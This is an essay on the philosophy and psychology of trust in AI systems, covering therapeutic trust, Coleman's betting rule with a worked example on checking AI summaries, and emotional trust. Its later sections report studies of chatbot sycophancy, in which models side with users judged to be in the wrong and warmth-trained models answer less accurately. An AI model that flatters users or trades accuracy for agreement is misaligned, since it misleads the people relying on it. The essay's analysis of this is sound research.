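The shopkeeper might hand over the till hoping that responsibility will keep the employee honest. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. Carter's *Therapeutic trust* (2022) describes the difficulty it creates for definitions of trust. The truster is usually much less optimistic than people who trust in the ordinary way, so a definition either excludes these cases or has to stretch to fit them in. Hieronymi calls them cases of entrusting. She adds that an employee who thinks the shopkeeper's doubts are fair may welcome the chance and try to earn real trust, but one who thinks them unfair may resent the experiment as high-handed.

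When trust works, it can work better than surveillance. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, points out that a threat stops working once the other person finds a way round it, as does a trick once they see through it. But someone who accepts another's trust and sees it as a reason to be trustworthy will still have that reason through many changes of circumstance.

Relying on a chatbot does not in itself make it more reliable. It may answer more carefully when a user says she will act on its answer, but she would get the same benefit by typing those words with no intention of relying on it, and no benefit if she relied on it without saying so. Any improvement also usually ends with the conversation, because one user's reliance does not retrain the model. Developers may train later versions on users' reactions, but approval from users who cannot check the answers would reward convincing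 answers, whether or not they are correct. Users who want a better system would do more good by reporting its mistakes. Therapeutic trust might have some effect on the developer's staff, who can recognise that people are counting on them, though the prospect of losing customers probably has more.

Trust between people also has a value apart from its results. Simpson argues that relying on someone through threats or manipulation uses them as a tool, whereas trusting them expresses respect. This is why evidence against an accused friend can leave us torn, although Simpson thinks trust should normally follow the evidence. A user has much less reason to go beyond the evidence for the sake of an AI system, unless it turns out to be something that can be owed respect. That leaves the practical value of reliance, which Simpson calls an "agency multiplier" because it lets people do far more than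 they could alone.

### When reliance is a good bet

The sociologist James Coleman gave the standard rule for judging that practical value. *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (Coleman, 1982) starts with a Norwegian shipowner telephoning Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon. He says that a shipyard in Amsterdam will not release his repaired ship without £200,000 in cash. A manager arranges the payment within minutes, with no contract. The bank can expect more business from the shipowner if he is honest and solvent, but it may lose the £200,000 if he is not.

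Coleman treats this as a bet. In the rule, which he restated in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), p is the chance that the other party comes through, G is what the truster gains if they do, and L is what the truster loses if they don't. It is rational to rely on them when

p/(1 − p) > L/G.

The left side is the odds of success. The rule requires the expected gain, pG, to exceed the expected loss, (1 − p)L, which means that p must be greater than L/(L + G). If the shipowner's future business was worth £2,000 to Hambros, the manager needed to be more than 99% sure of him. The rule assumes that the truster neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake, so that a one in ten chance of losing £1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of £100.

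Goodwill and obligation enter the rule only as possible reasons for a high p, so it is best read as a rule for reliance, which people who reject the betting view of trust can still use. Hieronymi's distinction fits within the rule, because the usefulness of relying is part of G, while p has to rest on evidence. A deadline makes a quick answer more valuable to a user, so she can reasonably accept a somewhat less reliable one, but the deadline gives her no reason to think the answer is more reliable.

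Of the three quantities, p is often the hardest to know. The Hambros manager described his decision as an equation with one unknown. Coleman explains the bank's desire for information in the same terms, because learning more is worthwhile until p is clearly above or below the critical value. It is hard to say where a lay user of an AI system could get an estimate of p.

People can be misled about the other quantities too. Gabbay and Leenders (2002), in *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*, studied a company that sold water and air filters through a network of distributors, who earned commission on the sales of anyone they recruited. Over a year of observation and interviews, they recorded the stories that recruiters told. One man said he made about $170,000 a year and had expected more. Others described recruiting friends as doing them a favour, which made an apparent drawback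 look like a benefit. When the promised gain is large enough, joining looks rational even to someone who thinks the story is probably false. Gabbay and Leenders conclude that recruits are open to this influence because they are rational, and argue that recruiters tell themselves similar stories to justify having joined. People who hear a lot about the hours an AI product will save and little about its error rate could be misled in the same way.

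### A worked example

An office worker is thinking of using an AI system to summarise a long document. An accurate summary would save her $60 of time, and an error she didn't notice would cost her $1,200, so the ratio of loss to gain, L/G, is 20. Relying on the summary without checking it is better than doing without it only if p, the probability that it is accurate, is greater than 1,200/1,260, or about 0.952. A system that is right 19 times out of 20 is slightly below this threshold.

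She could also spend $15 on a check that catches 90% of errors and never raises a false alarm. If it finds an error, she abandons the task at no further loss. A faulty summary then costs her $120 on average instead of $1,200. Her expected gain is 60p − 120(1 − p) − 15, which is positive whenever p is greater than 0.75, so the check makes a much less reliable system worth using.

The check costs her $15 on every summary and saves her an average of $1,080 on each faulty one, so it is worth doing only if more than about one summary in 72 is faulty. If the system is so good that p, the probability that a summary is not faulty, is above about 0.986, she should skip the check.

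| Chance that the summary is accurate (p) | Expected result without the check | Expected result with the check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −$318.00 | −$9.00 | Do without the summary |
| 0.93 | −$28.20 | $32.40 | Check it |
| 0.97 | $22.20 | $39.60 | Check it |
| 0.99 | $47.40 | $43.20 | Rely on it unchecked |

Suppose she believes that p is 0.99 when it is really 0.93. She skips the check, which is sound reasoning given that belief, and expects to gain $47.40 per summary, but she loses an average of $28.20. Over 100 summaries, she expects to gain $4,740 but loses $2,820, because the 93 good summaries are worth $5,580 and the seven bad ones cost $8,400. If she had checked them all, she would have gained $3,240.

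If she made the opposite mistake and believed that p was 0.93 when it was 0.99, unnecessary checks would cost her $4.20 per summary, compared with $60.60 for being overconfident. A user in this example who is unsure of p should therefore lean towards checking. The advice would be different if her doubts made her stop using the system, since that would cost her $47.40 per summary at a p of 0.99.

The example gives her a cheap and effective check, which people in many real cases lack. A patient reading a chatbot's account of her blood test, for instance, may have none. For someone who can't check, using the system with a p of 0.93 is worse than not using it, though it is worth $32.40 per summary to someone who can. Lay users can therefore need a more reliable system than experts do, even when both have the same amount to gain and lose.

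### Weighing trust against perceived risk

Researchers who study automation often describe reliance as the result of a looser comparison. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) try to reconcile the field's two most cited definitions of trust. John Lee and Katrina See define it as an attitude, roughly the view that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation. Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. In Wisniewski and colleagues' model, a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and the result is trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention to rely.

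This explains why what people say and what they choose can differ without being inconsistent. A driver may say that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour and then stay on her usual road. She may have a high opinion of the system but a higher one of the road she knows.

In this model, "perceived risk" has an unusual meaning. It covers what the person expects to happen without the system, including the good outcomes, rather than how dangerous the system seems. Mayer and colleagues describe perceived risk as a threshold that trust has to exceed, so more risk makes reliance less likely. But in this model, worse prospects without the system make it more attractive. For example, a driver who hears that the motorway is jammed has more reason to follow the suggested detour. Two studies that define the term differently could therefore report opposite effects of "perceived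 risk" on reliance and both be right.

The model improves on the simple use of Coleman's rule, which set the value of doing without the summary at zero. Suppose the office worker would otherwise write the summary herself and make a $1,200 mistake one time in 20. Doing without the system then costs her an average of $60, and even relying on it unchecked is better once p is above about 0.905. If she wrongly believes she is that careless, she may accept unchecked summaries from a system whose p she correctly puts at 0.93, and lose money by it. People can therefore rely too much on a system because they underrate themselves, even if they judge the system accurately. Wisniewski and colleagues make the same point with a driver who has an accurate view of her navigation system but too little confidence in her own judgement of the traffic.

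They call a decision about whether to rely on a system appropriate when it is the better choice given the actual prospects with and without the system. In one of their cases, an accident has blocked every lane of a motorway, and an excellent navigation system suggests taking the next exit. A driver who remembers a bad experience with the system, and who recently got through heavy traffic quickly, stays on the motorway and arrives late. They call this inappropriate distrust, but by distrust they mean only a decision not to rely on the system, which need not involve any suspicion of it.

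The model explains less about how people weigh possible outcomes. Two people with identical perceptions may choose differently because one focuses on the most likely outcome and the other on the worst. Wisniewski and colleagues leave this weighing to the psychology of decision-making and concede that people's own reports give only limited insight into it. Without independent evidence of how a person weighs outcomes, almost any choice would fit the model.

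### Do higher stakes change what one should believe?

If a missed error in the summary cost $12,000 instead of $1,200, unchecked reliance would require a p above 0.995, and checked reliance a p above 0.964. The higher stakes affect what the office worker should do, even though the system is no worse and she has learned nothing new about it. The bank case raises the question of whether stakes also affect what she should believe. In that case, Hi and Lo have the same memory of a bank opening on a Saturday, but only Hi will lose his home if it is closed.

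One answer is that the stakes affect only action. Hi and Lo may be equally confident that the bank will open, but Hi has far more reason to go today in case it doesn't. The betting view of trust leads naturally to this answer because, as Nickel and Vaesen explain, a person who bets need not believe outright that the other party will perform, only that it is likely enough given what she could gain and lose.

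The other answer is that high stakes raise the standard for belief itself, so that Lo knows the bank will be open and Hi does not. This view is supported by how odd it would sound for Hi to say that he knows the bank will be open tomorrow but is going out in the rain today in case it isn't. If he knew, it seems he could stay at home. But the view makes knowledge depend on matters that have nothing to do with the bank. Hi could come to know that it will be open by paying off his mortgage, because he would then have less at stake. Hi may also be too worried to feel sure, in which case the stakes have changed his confidence rather than the standard his belief has to meet.

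Hieronymi's argument limits the second view. The size of Hi's possible loss is not evidence that the bank will be closed, so it can't count against the belief the way a notice on the door would. At most, it could determine how much evidence Hi needs before he treats the question as settled.

The first answer seems sufficient for most decisions about AI systems. Under it, a patient can consistently believe that a chatbot has probably explained her test correctly and still ask her doctor to confirm it. But the second answer may be useful advice even if it is mistaken about knowledge. People who tell themselves that an answer is right tend to stop thinking about the remaining chance that it is wrong, so someone with a lot to lose may do better to keep the question open. She also has to consider whether her estimate of p still applies, because a serious case may differ from the routine ones she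 based it on.

### Trusting well and trusting by luck

We can't judge whether someone has trusted well from the outcome alone, because a good bet can lose and vice versa. If p, the chance that a summary is accurate, is 0.93 and errors are independent, a user has about a 48% chance of getting ten accurate summaries in a row. Nearly half of the people who wrongly believed that p was 0.99 would therefore see no errors in their first ten summaries to correct that belief.

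In *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, Carter treats trusting as a performance that can be more or less skilful, like archery. He adapts the idea from Ernest Sosa, who explains knowledge as belief that reaches the truth through ability. The aim of trusting is for the other party to take care of things as entrusted. A person is competent at trusting if she is disposed to succeed reliably enough when risk and difficulty are within normal bounds and she is in a fit state, for example not drugged or tricked into trusting. What counts as reliable enough varies with the activity. A baseball player can be a competent hitter with a success rate of about 30%, while someone who falls off a bicycle half the time cannot ride one. People can lack this competence because they are naive, or because they are so cynical that they miss help they could safely have accepted.

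A person can be competent in deciding whom to trust and still succeed only by luck. In one of Carter's cases, Inspector Pazzi, who is hunting an art thief, relies on a museum curator, Dr. Fell, who has always been trustworthy. But the thief is Fell's lover, and Fell flips a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi. Pazzi chose well, but he gets what he wanted only because the coin lands in his favour. Carter calls trust "apt" only when it succeeds because of the truster's skill. A user would be in Pazzi's position if an AI system with an excellent record failed to read one page of her document and invented a figure that happened to be right.

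Even apt trust can be fragile. Carter's Mr. X greatly overestimates his own charm. He gives Mrs. Y some information in an ordinary situation, where his judgement is reliable, and she keeps it to herself. But he would just as readily have told her something she could have made a fortune by revealing. He trusted aptly without knowing the limits of his ability to judge people. Someone who is good at spotting errors in summaries of her own field, but relies just as confidently on summaries of tax law, is in much the same position.

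Carter's second level of trust, which he calls "convictive", corrects this. The truster can reliably judge the limits of her own competence, and she trusts because she judges that she is within them. A correct judgement isn't enough if she doesn't base her trust on it. In another of Carter's cases, Sherlock correctly judges that he can safely trust Mrs. Hudson with an important task, but he is bored and tosses a coin to decide whether he will.

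An attraction of this account is that it allows reflection without spoiling trust. A parent who spends an evening out watching the babysitter through a hidden camera does not trust her. On Carter's view, the reflection involved in convictive trust is mainly about oneself, so it does not amount to watching the other person. This argument only partly succeeds, because to know whether he was within his limits, Mr. X would have had to consider what Mrs. Y stood to gain by betraying him, which means thinking about her. Still, asking once whether one can judge a system's work on a task is very different from watching everything the system does.

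People don't have to guard against every risk. Carter thinks that a lender can trust a borrower as well as possible without considering that the world's banking systems might crash. It is harder to say which risks a user of an AI system can ignore. She can surely ignore the possibility that the data centre will burn down while it is processing her document, but probably not the possibility that the developer has changed the model since she last tested it.

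Carter writes about trust between people, but most of his account also applies to reliance on machines. It is least helpful when the stakes are highest. He does not count failures under excessive risk against a person's competence, so a good record with everyday questions does not guarantee that someone will judge well in an emergency. People also need feedback to become skilled at trusting. An archer sees where each arrow lands, but a patient who accepts a chatbot's explanation of her blood test may never find out whether it was right.

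## How do feelings and moral expectations enter the decision to trust?

Coleman's rule for a good bet requires estimating how likely the other party is to prove trustworthy, and few people do this by counting successes and failures. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel or a blood test often has a feeling about the answer before she has any evidence for it. She may also think she is owed an honest answer. Philosophers disagree about whether these feelings and expectations are part of trust or only accompany it. Recent experiments suggest that a chatbot can produce the feelings quite easily, whether or not its answers are right, which is a more practical worry.

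### Trust as optimism

The philosopher Karen Jones argued in 1996 that to trust someone is to feel optimistic that their goodwill and competence extend to the matter at hand, and to expect them to be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. This optimism need not involve a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a neighbour who has borrowed some garden tools. You trust her to return them only if you are optimistic that she will, whether or not you also believe it.

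This feeling affects how people see risks because it changes which possibilities they consider. Suppose a friend is late. A suspicious person thinks she doesn't care about other people's feelings, while a trusting one assumes that her train was delayed. Jones wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another". The possibility of being slighted hardly occurs to the trusting person, so she doesn't estimate how likely it is. Jones recognised the danger in this, since a possibility that a trusting person overlooks may be the true one, and she returned to it in later work on how trust sustains itself.

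Bernd Lahno went further in 2001 and called trust an emotion. He thinks of emotions partly as patterns of attention. Fear makes someone walking down a dark street notice footsteps and doorways, and trust similarly makes some features of a person stand out while others fade. Someone who trusts sees the other person as connected to her by shared aims, values or norms. Nobody can produce an emotion just by deciding to, so on Lahno's view the student in the trust circle can decide to fall but not to trust. Hieronymi reached much the same conclusion, but argued from the premise that trust has to respond to evidence.

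Philosophers who think of trust as a belief argue, against Jones, that optimism is too easy to have. Suppose you lend £100 to a relative with a terrible record of repaying debts. You may feel hopeful that this time will be different, even though you stopped trusting the relative years ago. Jones could reply that hoping for the money is different from being optimistic about the relative's goodwill and competence. That seems right, but she would still have to explain how optimism about a person differs from wishful thinking about them when the evidence is bad. In Jones's favour, people do seem able to believe something without having the feeling that usually goes with it. A nervous passenger may firmly believe that the plane will land safely and still be unable to relax.

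It makes little difference to someone using an AI system whether optimism is trust or only causes it, because in both cases she will misjudge the system if her optimism comes from something unrelated to how good the system is. Jones thought that people can rely on machinery but not trust it, because goodwill requires a will, although she allowed that artificial agents might be trusted. People can have feelings about a system's goodwill even if it has none.

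### What produces these feelings towards a chatbot

One cause is agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much. They first tested 11 models in 2025 and found that, on average, the models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

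They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

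Participants then rated the chatbot from 0 to 7 on two kinds of trust. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the items in the preprint of the same paper. The moral trust items included whether the system was truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it had goodwill. For performance trust, participants rated whether it was capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous. The two scales come fairly close to goodwill and competence in Jones's account.

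In the live conversations, approval from the chatbot raised performance trust by 0.43 points (8%) and moral trust by 0.45 points (9%), compared with disapproval. People also said they were 13% more likely to use the approving chatbot again. After talking to it, they were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

These effects on trust are modest, and the comparison makes them hard to interpret. Both chatbots took a side, so some of the gap may have come from people marking down the one that criticised them. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the right, so some of the approval may have been deserved. The imagined disputes avoid that problem because the forum had given a verdict, and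 people rated the reply that contradicted it as more capable and dependable.

A humanlike manner had less effect than agreement. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes (804 participants), half of the replies had the warm, informal tone of a close friend and half had a neutral, machine-like tone. The friendly tone did not reliably raise either kind of trust by itself, but it reduced the effect of approval on moral trust, perhaps because a friendly reply already seemed well-meaning even when critical. It made no detectable difference to how far the reply changed people's view of the dispute.

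The other experiment with imagined disputes found that people can distrust a source and still be influenced by it. An AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some of the 801 participants that their reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. People who thought a human had written the reply rated it about 1.1 points higher on moral trust and 0.6 points higher on performance trust. But approval changed their judgement of the dispute by about the same amount whichever label they saw. So users who say they don't much trust chatbots can still be influenced by a chatbot's flattery.

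The effect of such feelings on behaviour may depend on the stakes. Su, in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, asked 227 US adults to read a conversation between a chatbot and a woman called Anna, who had either received a security alert about her Google account or noticed changes in how many bus passengers wore masks. Within each scenario, the chatbot gave the same advice in either a precise or a supportive style. Supportive language raised affective trust, the sense that the chatbot cares and is safe to rely on. Precise language had little effect on cognitive trust, which is confidence in the chatbot's competence and reliability. Cognitive trust was the best predictor of following the advice, while affective trust predicted it only when the risk was low.

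This only weakly supports the idea that people set their feelings aside when they have a lot to lose. The study had eight versions, with fewer than 30 readers each on average. Anna was also a college student in the low-risk versions and a woman in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk ones, so the results could partly reflect what readers think older people need. Su also measured trust instead of assigning it, so trust may have made people follow the advice, or people who liked the advice may then have rated the chatbot more highly.

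### Is a pleasant manner evidence of accuracy?

How much weight a chatbot's approval deserves depends on how often it approves of people who are in the wrong. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that she was right in a quarrel. Suppose also that the chatbot approves of everyone who was right, which is the best case, and of 51% of those who were wrong, as the models did with the forum's posts. If it approves of her, the chance that she was right rises to 1/(1 + 0.51), or about 66%. If it approved of only 10% of people who were wrong, the chance would rise to about 91%.

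In this best case, she would learn far more from criticism than from approval, since the chatbot would never criticise anyone who was right. Real chatbots do make that mistake, and the forum's verdicts are not always correct. Still, when any adviser is reluctant to criticise, their criticism is stronger evidence than their approval, even though people trust the approval more.

Warmth seems to be a misleading sign of reliability in some models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had the chatbot's replies in real conversations with people rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models on these rewritten conversations, including GPT-4o and several smaller models with freely available weights. Then they asked the original and warm versions the same factual and medical questions.

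On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often. The difference was 8.6 points on medical questions, 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. It was smallest, at 5.2 points, when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

To check whether any extra training might have damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct and emotionally neutral. The cold versions mostly did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm versions also scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. They could still answer correctly, but they did so less often when it meant contradicting someone,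 a problem that ordinary benchmarks could miss.

All five models date from 2024, and developers may since have found ways to train for warmth without losing accuracy. Each comparison was also between two versions of the same model, whereas competing products differ in much besides tone, so a warm chatbot from one company could easily be more accurate than a cold one from another. The result therefore gives users little reason to prefer a cold chatbot, though it does remove any reason to treat warmth as a sign of accuracy.

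Warmth is sometimes a good reason to trust a person. A doctor who remembers a patient's worries and calls after hours is giving up time, and she is more likely to do this if she cares what happens to the patient. Her kindness is therefore some evidence that she will read the next test result carefully. A chatbot gives up nothing by sounding concerned. Its developer can choose its tone in training and use the same tone in millions of conversations, so its warmth is mainly evidence of what the developer thinks users like.

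### Disappointment and betrayal

Feelings about a trusted person usually come with views about how that person ought to behave. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on new security guards to scare off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits. But they trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want no harm to come to them.

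Customers who rely on people's fear of a shop's guards will be disappointed if the guards frighten no one, but customers who trust the shopkeeper are betrayed if he knowingly sells them bad food. Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will" or lack of goodwill. She points out that comedians rely on their audiences' reactions, and blackmailers on their victims' fear, without trusting them.

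Baier's account also explains why people trust when they could rely on fear or self-interest. Nobody can list in advance everything a babysitter should do, so parents leave a good deal to the babysitter's discretion. That discretion has limits, and goodwill alone does not make someone respect them. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. People who ask for advice also leave a lot to the adviser's discretion, including which unwelcome facts to mention. An adviser who leaves out all of them has failed, even if the conversation was pleasant.

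Other philosophers hold that trust involves a moral expectation but does not require goodwill. On Hawley's commitment account, a colleague whose leftover lunch you usually eat owes you no apology on a day when there are no leftovers, unless the two of you had planned to eat together. Nickel similarly argued in 2007 that to trust someone to do something is to ascribe to them an obligation to do it. Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, in which you rely on someone to do something and believe they will do it, from affective trust, in which you think they ought to do it and will do it for that reason.

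An obligation makes good behaviour more likely only if the person recognises it or somebody enforces it, but people easily slide from thinking that someone ought to do something to thinking that they will. A borrower with a terrible record ought to repay a loan just as much as one with a good record, but is less likely to. A patient may be right that a company selling a health chatbot owes her honest answers. This gives her grounds for complaint if an answer is misleading, but it makes the answer more likely to be correct only if the company takes the obligation seriously or faces a penalty for ignoring it.

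### Shared values

Goodwill is hard to judge in an institution, and people seem to look for shared values instead. In the 1990s, psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that most people can't assess whether a regulator is competent, so they ask whether it seems to share the values they think matter for the issue. Researchers call this perceived match in values salient value similarity.

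Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, tested the idea on three sets of British data about genetically modified food. Their results partly supported it, since judgements about shared values seemed to come before other important judgements about trust. But people's existing attitudes to genetically modified food, and the attitudes they attributed to the other party, predicted whether they would see shared values. Someone who opposes such food and thinks the regulator favours it will tend to conclude that the regulator has different values, and then to trust it less in other ways.

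Poortinga and Pidgeon suspect that many of these answers express a single general attitude towards genetically modified food. People's answers about a regulator's values and about its trustworthiness may both reflect whether they like what it regulates. If so, a strong correlation between perceived shared values and trust would not show that one causes the other, and the effect of shared values would be hard to measure.

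Sycophancy has a similar effect, since in both cases people trust a source more when it seems to be on their side on the issue. A chatbot that adopts a user's opinions can appear to share her values within a few sentences, although it might have agreed just as readily with someone who disagrees with her.

Still, people can have good reason to care about a regulator's values, because many of its decisions aren't purely technical. Scientists can estimate the chance that a modified crop will spread to neighbouring fields, but someone has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable for cheaper food. A regulator that gives farmers' losses the same weight as a particular person does is more likely to make decisions that person would accept after studying the evidence. Values matter much less when a question has a factual answer, such as whether a blood result is within the normal range.

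### An accurate score in an insurer's hands

Values and interests can also give people a reason to distrust a system that works well. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a system that scores people on their future risk of a wide range of illnesses. A health insurance company uses the scores to raise some customers' premiums or refuse them cover. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets all kinds of requirements. A customer would probably distrust it anyway, and Paaßen and colleagues think she could be justified.

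They suggest three possible grounds:

- the company makes more money if the system overestimates her risk, even if it does not in fact do so;
- she cannot see well enough how the system arrives at her score;
- a machine should never make decisions with such high stakes.

The company's incentive is evidence about the scores, and it can matter even if nobody disputes the system's accuracy. Suppose the system puts 90% of 1,000 customers in the correct price band, and each mistake makes a customer's annual premium $500 too high or too low. If the 100 mistakes are split evenly, 50 customers pay too much, 50 pay too little, and the company gains nothing overall. If the company puts every doubtful case in the higher band, all 100 pay too much and it gains $50,000 a year. The system is 90% accurate in both cases, but a customer's chance of being overcharged doubles from 5% to 10%.

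A certificate that reported the two kinds of mistake separately would remove most of this worry for the current version of the system. It would not cover the next version, and because she cannot see how the system works, she would not notice if the company biased that version.

No evidence about accuracy could answer the objection to machines making such decisions, or the simpler complaint that a perfectly accurate score might still harm a policyholder. If her doctor had the score, an accurate warning could lead to earlier treatment, but when her insurer has it, the same warning raises her premium. Even with no reason to doubt the score, she has good reason to resist how the insurer uses it. Critics might say that she opposes a policy, and that calling this distrust of an AI system confuses two things. Paaßen and colleagues would probably accept part of this, since they hold that distrust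 concerns a particular use of a system in a particular social setting, and is not a property of the system.

They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance towards such a use, a partly rational and partly emotional sense that something about it is not right. They call it healthy because they think it can be appropriate and even desirable, for example in someone whose job is to oversee an AI system and who has to expect that it may fail.

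Unlike most people in discussions of trust, the customer also never decided to rely on the system. Paaßen and colleagues apply Luhmann's distinction between "risk", which is harm that might follow from one's own decision, and "danger", which is harm that comes from outside. In his terms, the insurer takes a risk by adopting the system, while its customers face a danger. Luhmann linked trust to risk alone, so on his view it makes no sense to ask the customers to trust the system. They can still question the insurer or campaign for rules about the system.

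Paaßen and colleagues raise several objections to their own idea. Distrust always rests on trust in something else. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis because it doesn't match what she has seen in other patients is trusting her own experience, and a person without such experience may have no basis for doubt. People may also be unable to act on distrust, for instance when their employer requires them to follow a system's output. And if institutions had to wait for everybody's unease to pass, they might delay systems that would do a lot of good.

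The insured customer's case is a good answer to the first of these objections, because her distrust rests on knowing how insurers make money, which takes no technical expertise. Paaßen and colleagues respond to the worry about delay by arguing that past cases of algorithmic discrimination, data theft and surveillance justify taking time over new uses. Their argument is persuasive for systems that institutions impose on people, but less so for a tool that a patient could choose to use herself, since she would be the one harmed by her misplaced distrust.

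### When is a feeling a reason?

A feeling about a system is evidence only to the extent that it would change if the system, or the people behind it, were different. The customer's unease is good evidence by this test, because it comes from knowing who profits from a high score, and much of it would go away if the score went only to her doctor. The comfort a user takes in a chatbot's approval is poor evidence, because a sycophantic chatbot would often have approved of her anyway. A sense that a regulator shares one's values is much stronger evidence when it rests on the regulator's past decisions than when it rests on slogans, which any regulator could adopt.

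There is a good case for counting feelings that pass this test as reasons, because people often notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is. The psychologist Yaacov Schul and colleagues describe distrust as including an uneasy sense that a situation isn't normal, even when nobody's interests obviously conflict. They found that people in a state of distrust did better than trusting people in unusual situations, where routine strategies work poorly. Someone who has repeatedly met discrimination by automated systems may also be right to be wary of a new one, even without knowing anything about its code. Lay users have little other evidence, so telling them to ignore their feelings could leave them worse informed.

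One argument against treating unease as evidence is that it adds nothing to whatever caused it. If the insurer's incentive is a reason for doubt, the customer should count the incentive but not her unease as well. This seems correct when she knows the cause, but otherwise her unease may be the only sign she has of it.

A more serious problem is that people learned these feelings from dealing with one another. Paaßen and colleagues note that psychologists have mostly studied distrust as a way of detecting dishonesty or bad intentions in other people, and they doubt that the same mechanisms help much with an AI system's output. A chatbot that invents a medical study shows none of the nervousness that might expose a human liar. According to the psychologist Ruth Mayo, distrust also makes people more likely to reject what is true, even as it makes them better at resisting false information.

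People are also poor at telling where their feelings came from. Participants in the sycophancy experiments often described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and Cheng and colleagues found that they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving chatbot. In the experiment that varied the label, approval influenced people more if they thought the adviser was objective. A user who is being flattered may therefore ask herself whether she is and sincerely answer no.

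These objections apply more strongly to feelings about a chatbot's manner than to feelings about the companies and institutions that use AI. People have long experience of salespeople, insurers and employers, and their suspicions are often well founded. They have much less experience of machines that can effortlessly sound like a caring friend.

When checking takes little effort, it is also safer to act on unease than on comfort, for the same reason that the office worker did better to check her summaries when she was unsure of them.

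Baier suggests that proper trust should survive both parties' becoming aware of it. One could also ask whether trust or distrust survives learning what caused it. A user who learns that her chatbot sides with about half of the people whom others judge to be in the wrong should trust its approval less. The insurance customer still has reason for distrust after examining its causes, because the company has an incentive to overcharge her.

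## Does trust lower perceived risk, or does perceived risk lower trust?

In surveys about hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and vaccines, people who trust those in charge of a hazard tend to think it less dangerous. Surveys about AI systems show much the same pattern. It is harder to say why. If a patient trusts a health chatbot and sees little danger in following its advice, her trust may have lowered her sense of the danger. But she may also trust the chatbot because its advice has never seemed dangerous, or she may like new technology in general and so answer questions about both trust and danger favourably.

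### Three explanations

The trust-first explanation is that trust lowers perceived risk. Most people can't work out how likely a nuclear reactor is to leak, so they think about who runs and inspects it. If they trust those people, they conclude that the danger is small.

The attitude-first explanation is that people's trust and their sense of the risk both follow from whether they already like or dislike a technology. Someone who opposes genetically modified crops will tend to think that the crops are dangerous and that the regulator is too close to the industry, without having inferred either belief from the other.

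The risk-first explanation is that people who come to see a technology as dangerous lose trust in whoever makes or allows it. For example, a passenger who reads about a near miss trusts the airline less.

These explanations have different practical consequences. If trust comes first, a company that won people's trust, honestly or not, would make its product seem safer without changing the product. If perceived risk comes first, praise for the company would do little to build trust until people thought the product was safe. If attitude comes first, neither praising the company nor reassuring people about the product's safety would work unless it changed how people felt about the technology as a whole.

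All three processes could occur in the same person at different times. A user might start with a vague liking for a chatbot, come to trust it and so worry less about its mistakes, then lose that trust after a scare. It is therefore useful to ask how much each process contributes in a given setting.

### The affect heuristic

The attitude-first explanation needs an account of how one attitude could shape several different judgements. The best-known account came from a puzzle about risks and benefits. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) points out that risk and benefit probably rise together in reality, because people tend to ban or abandon activities that are dangerous and useless. Yet people judge riskier things to be less beneficial. They rate smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and antibiotics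 as low in risk and high in benefit.

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on whether people liked the activity. People who liked it tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. Finucane and colleagues named this process the affect heuristic. Affect here means a quick feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental short cut. A person asked how risky nuclear power is consults her feeling about it, which is much easier than weighing the evidence, and she consults the same feeling when asked about its benefits.

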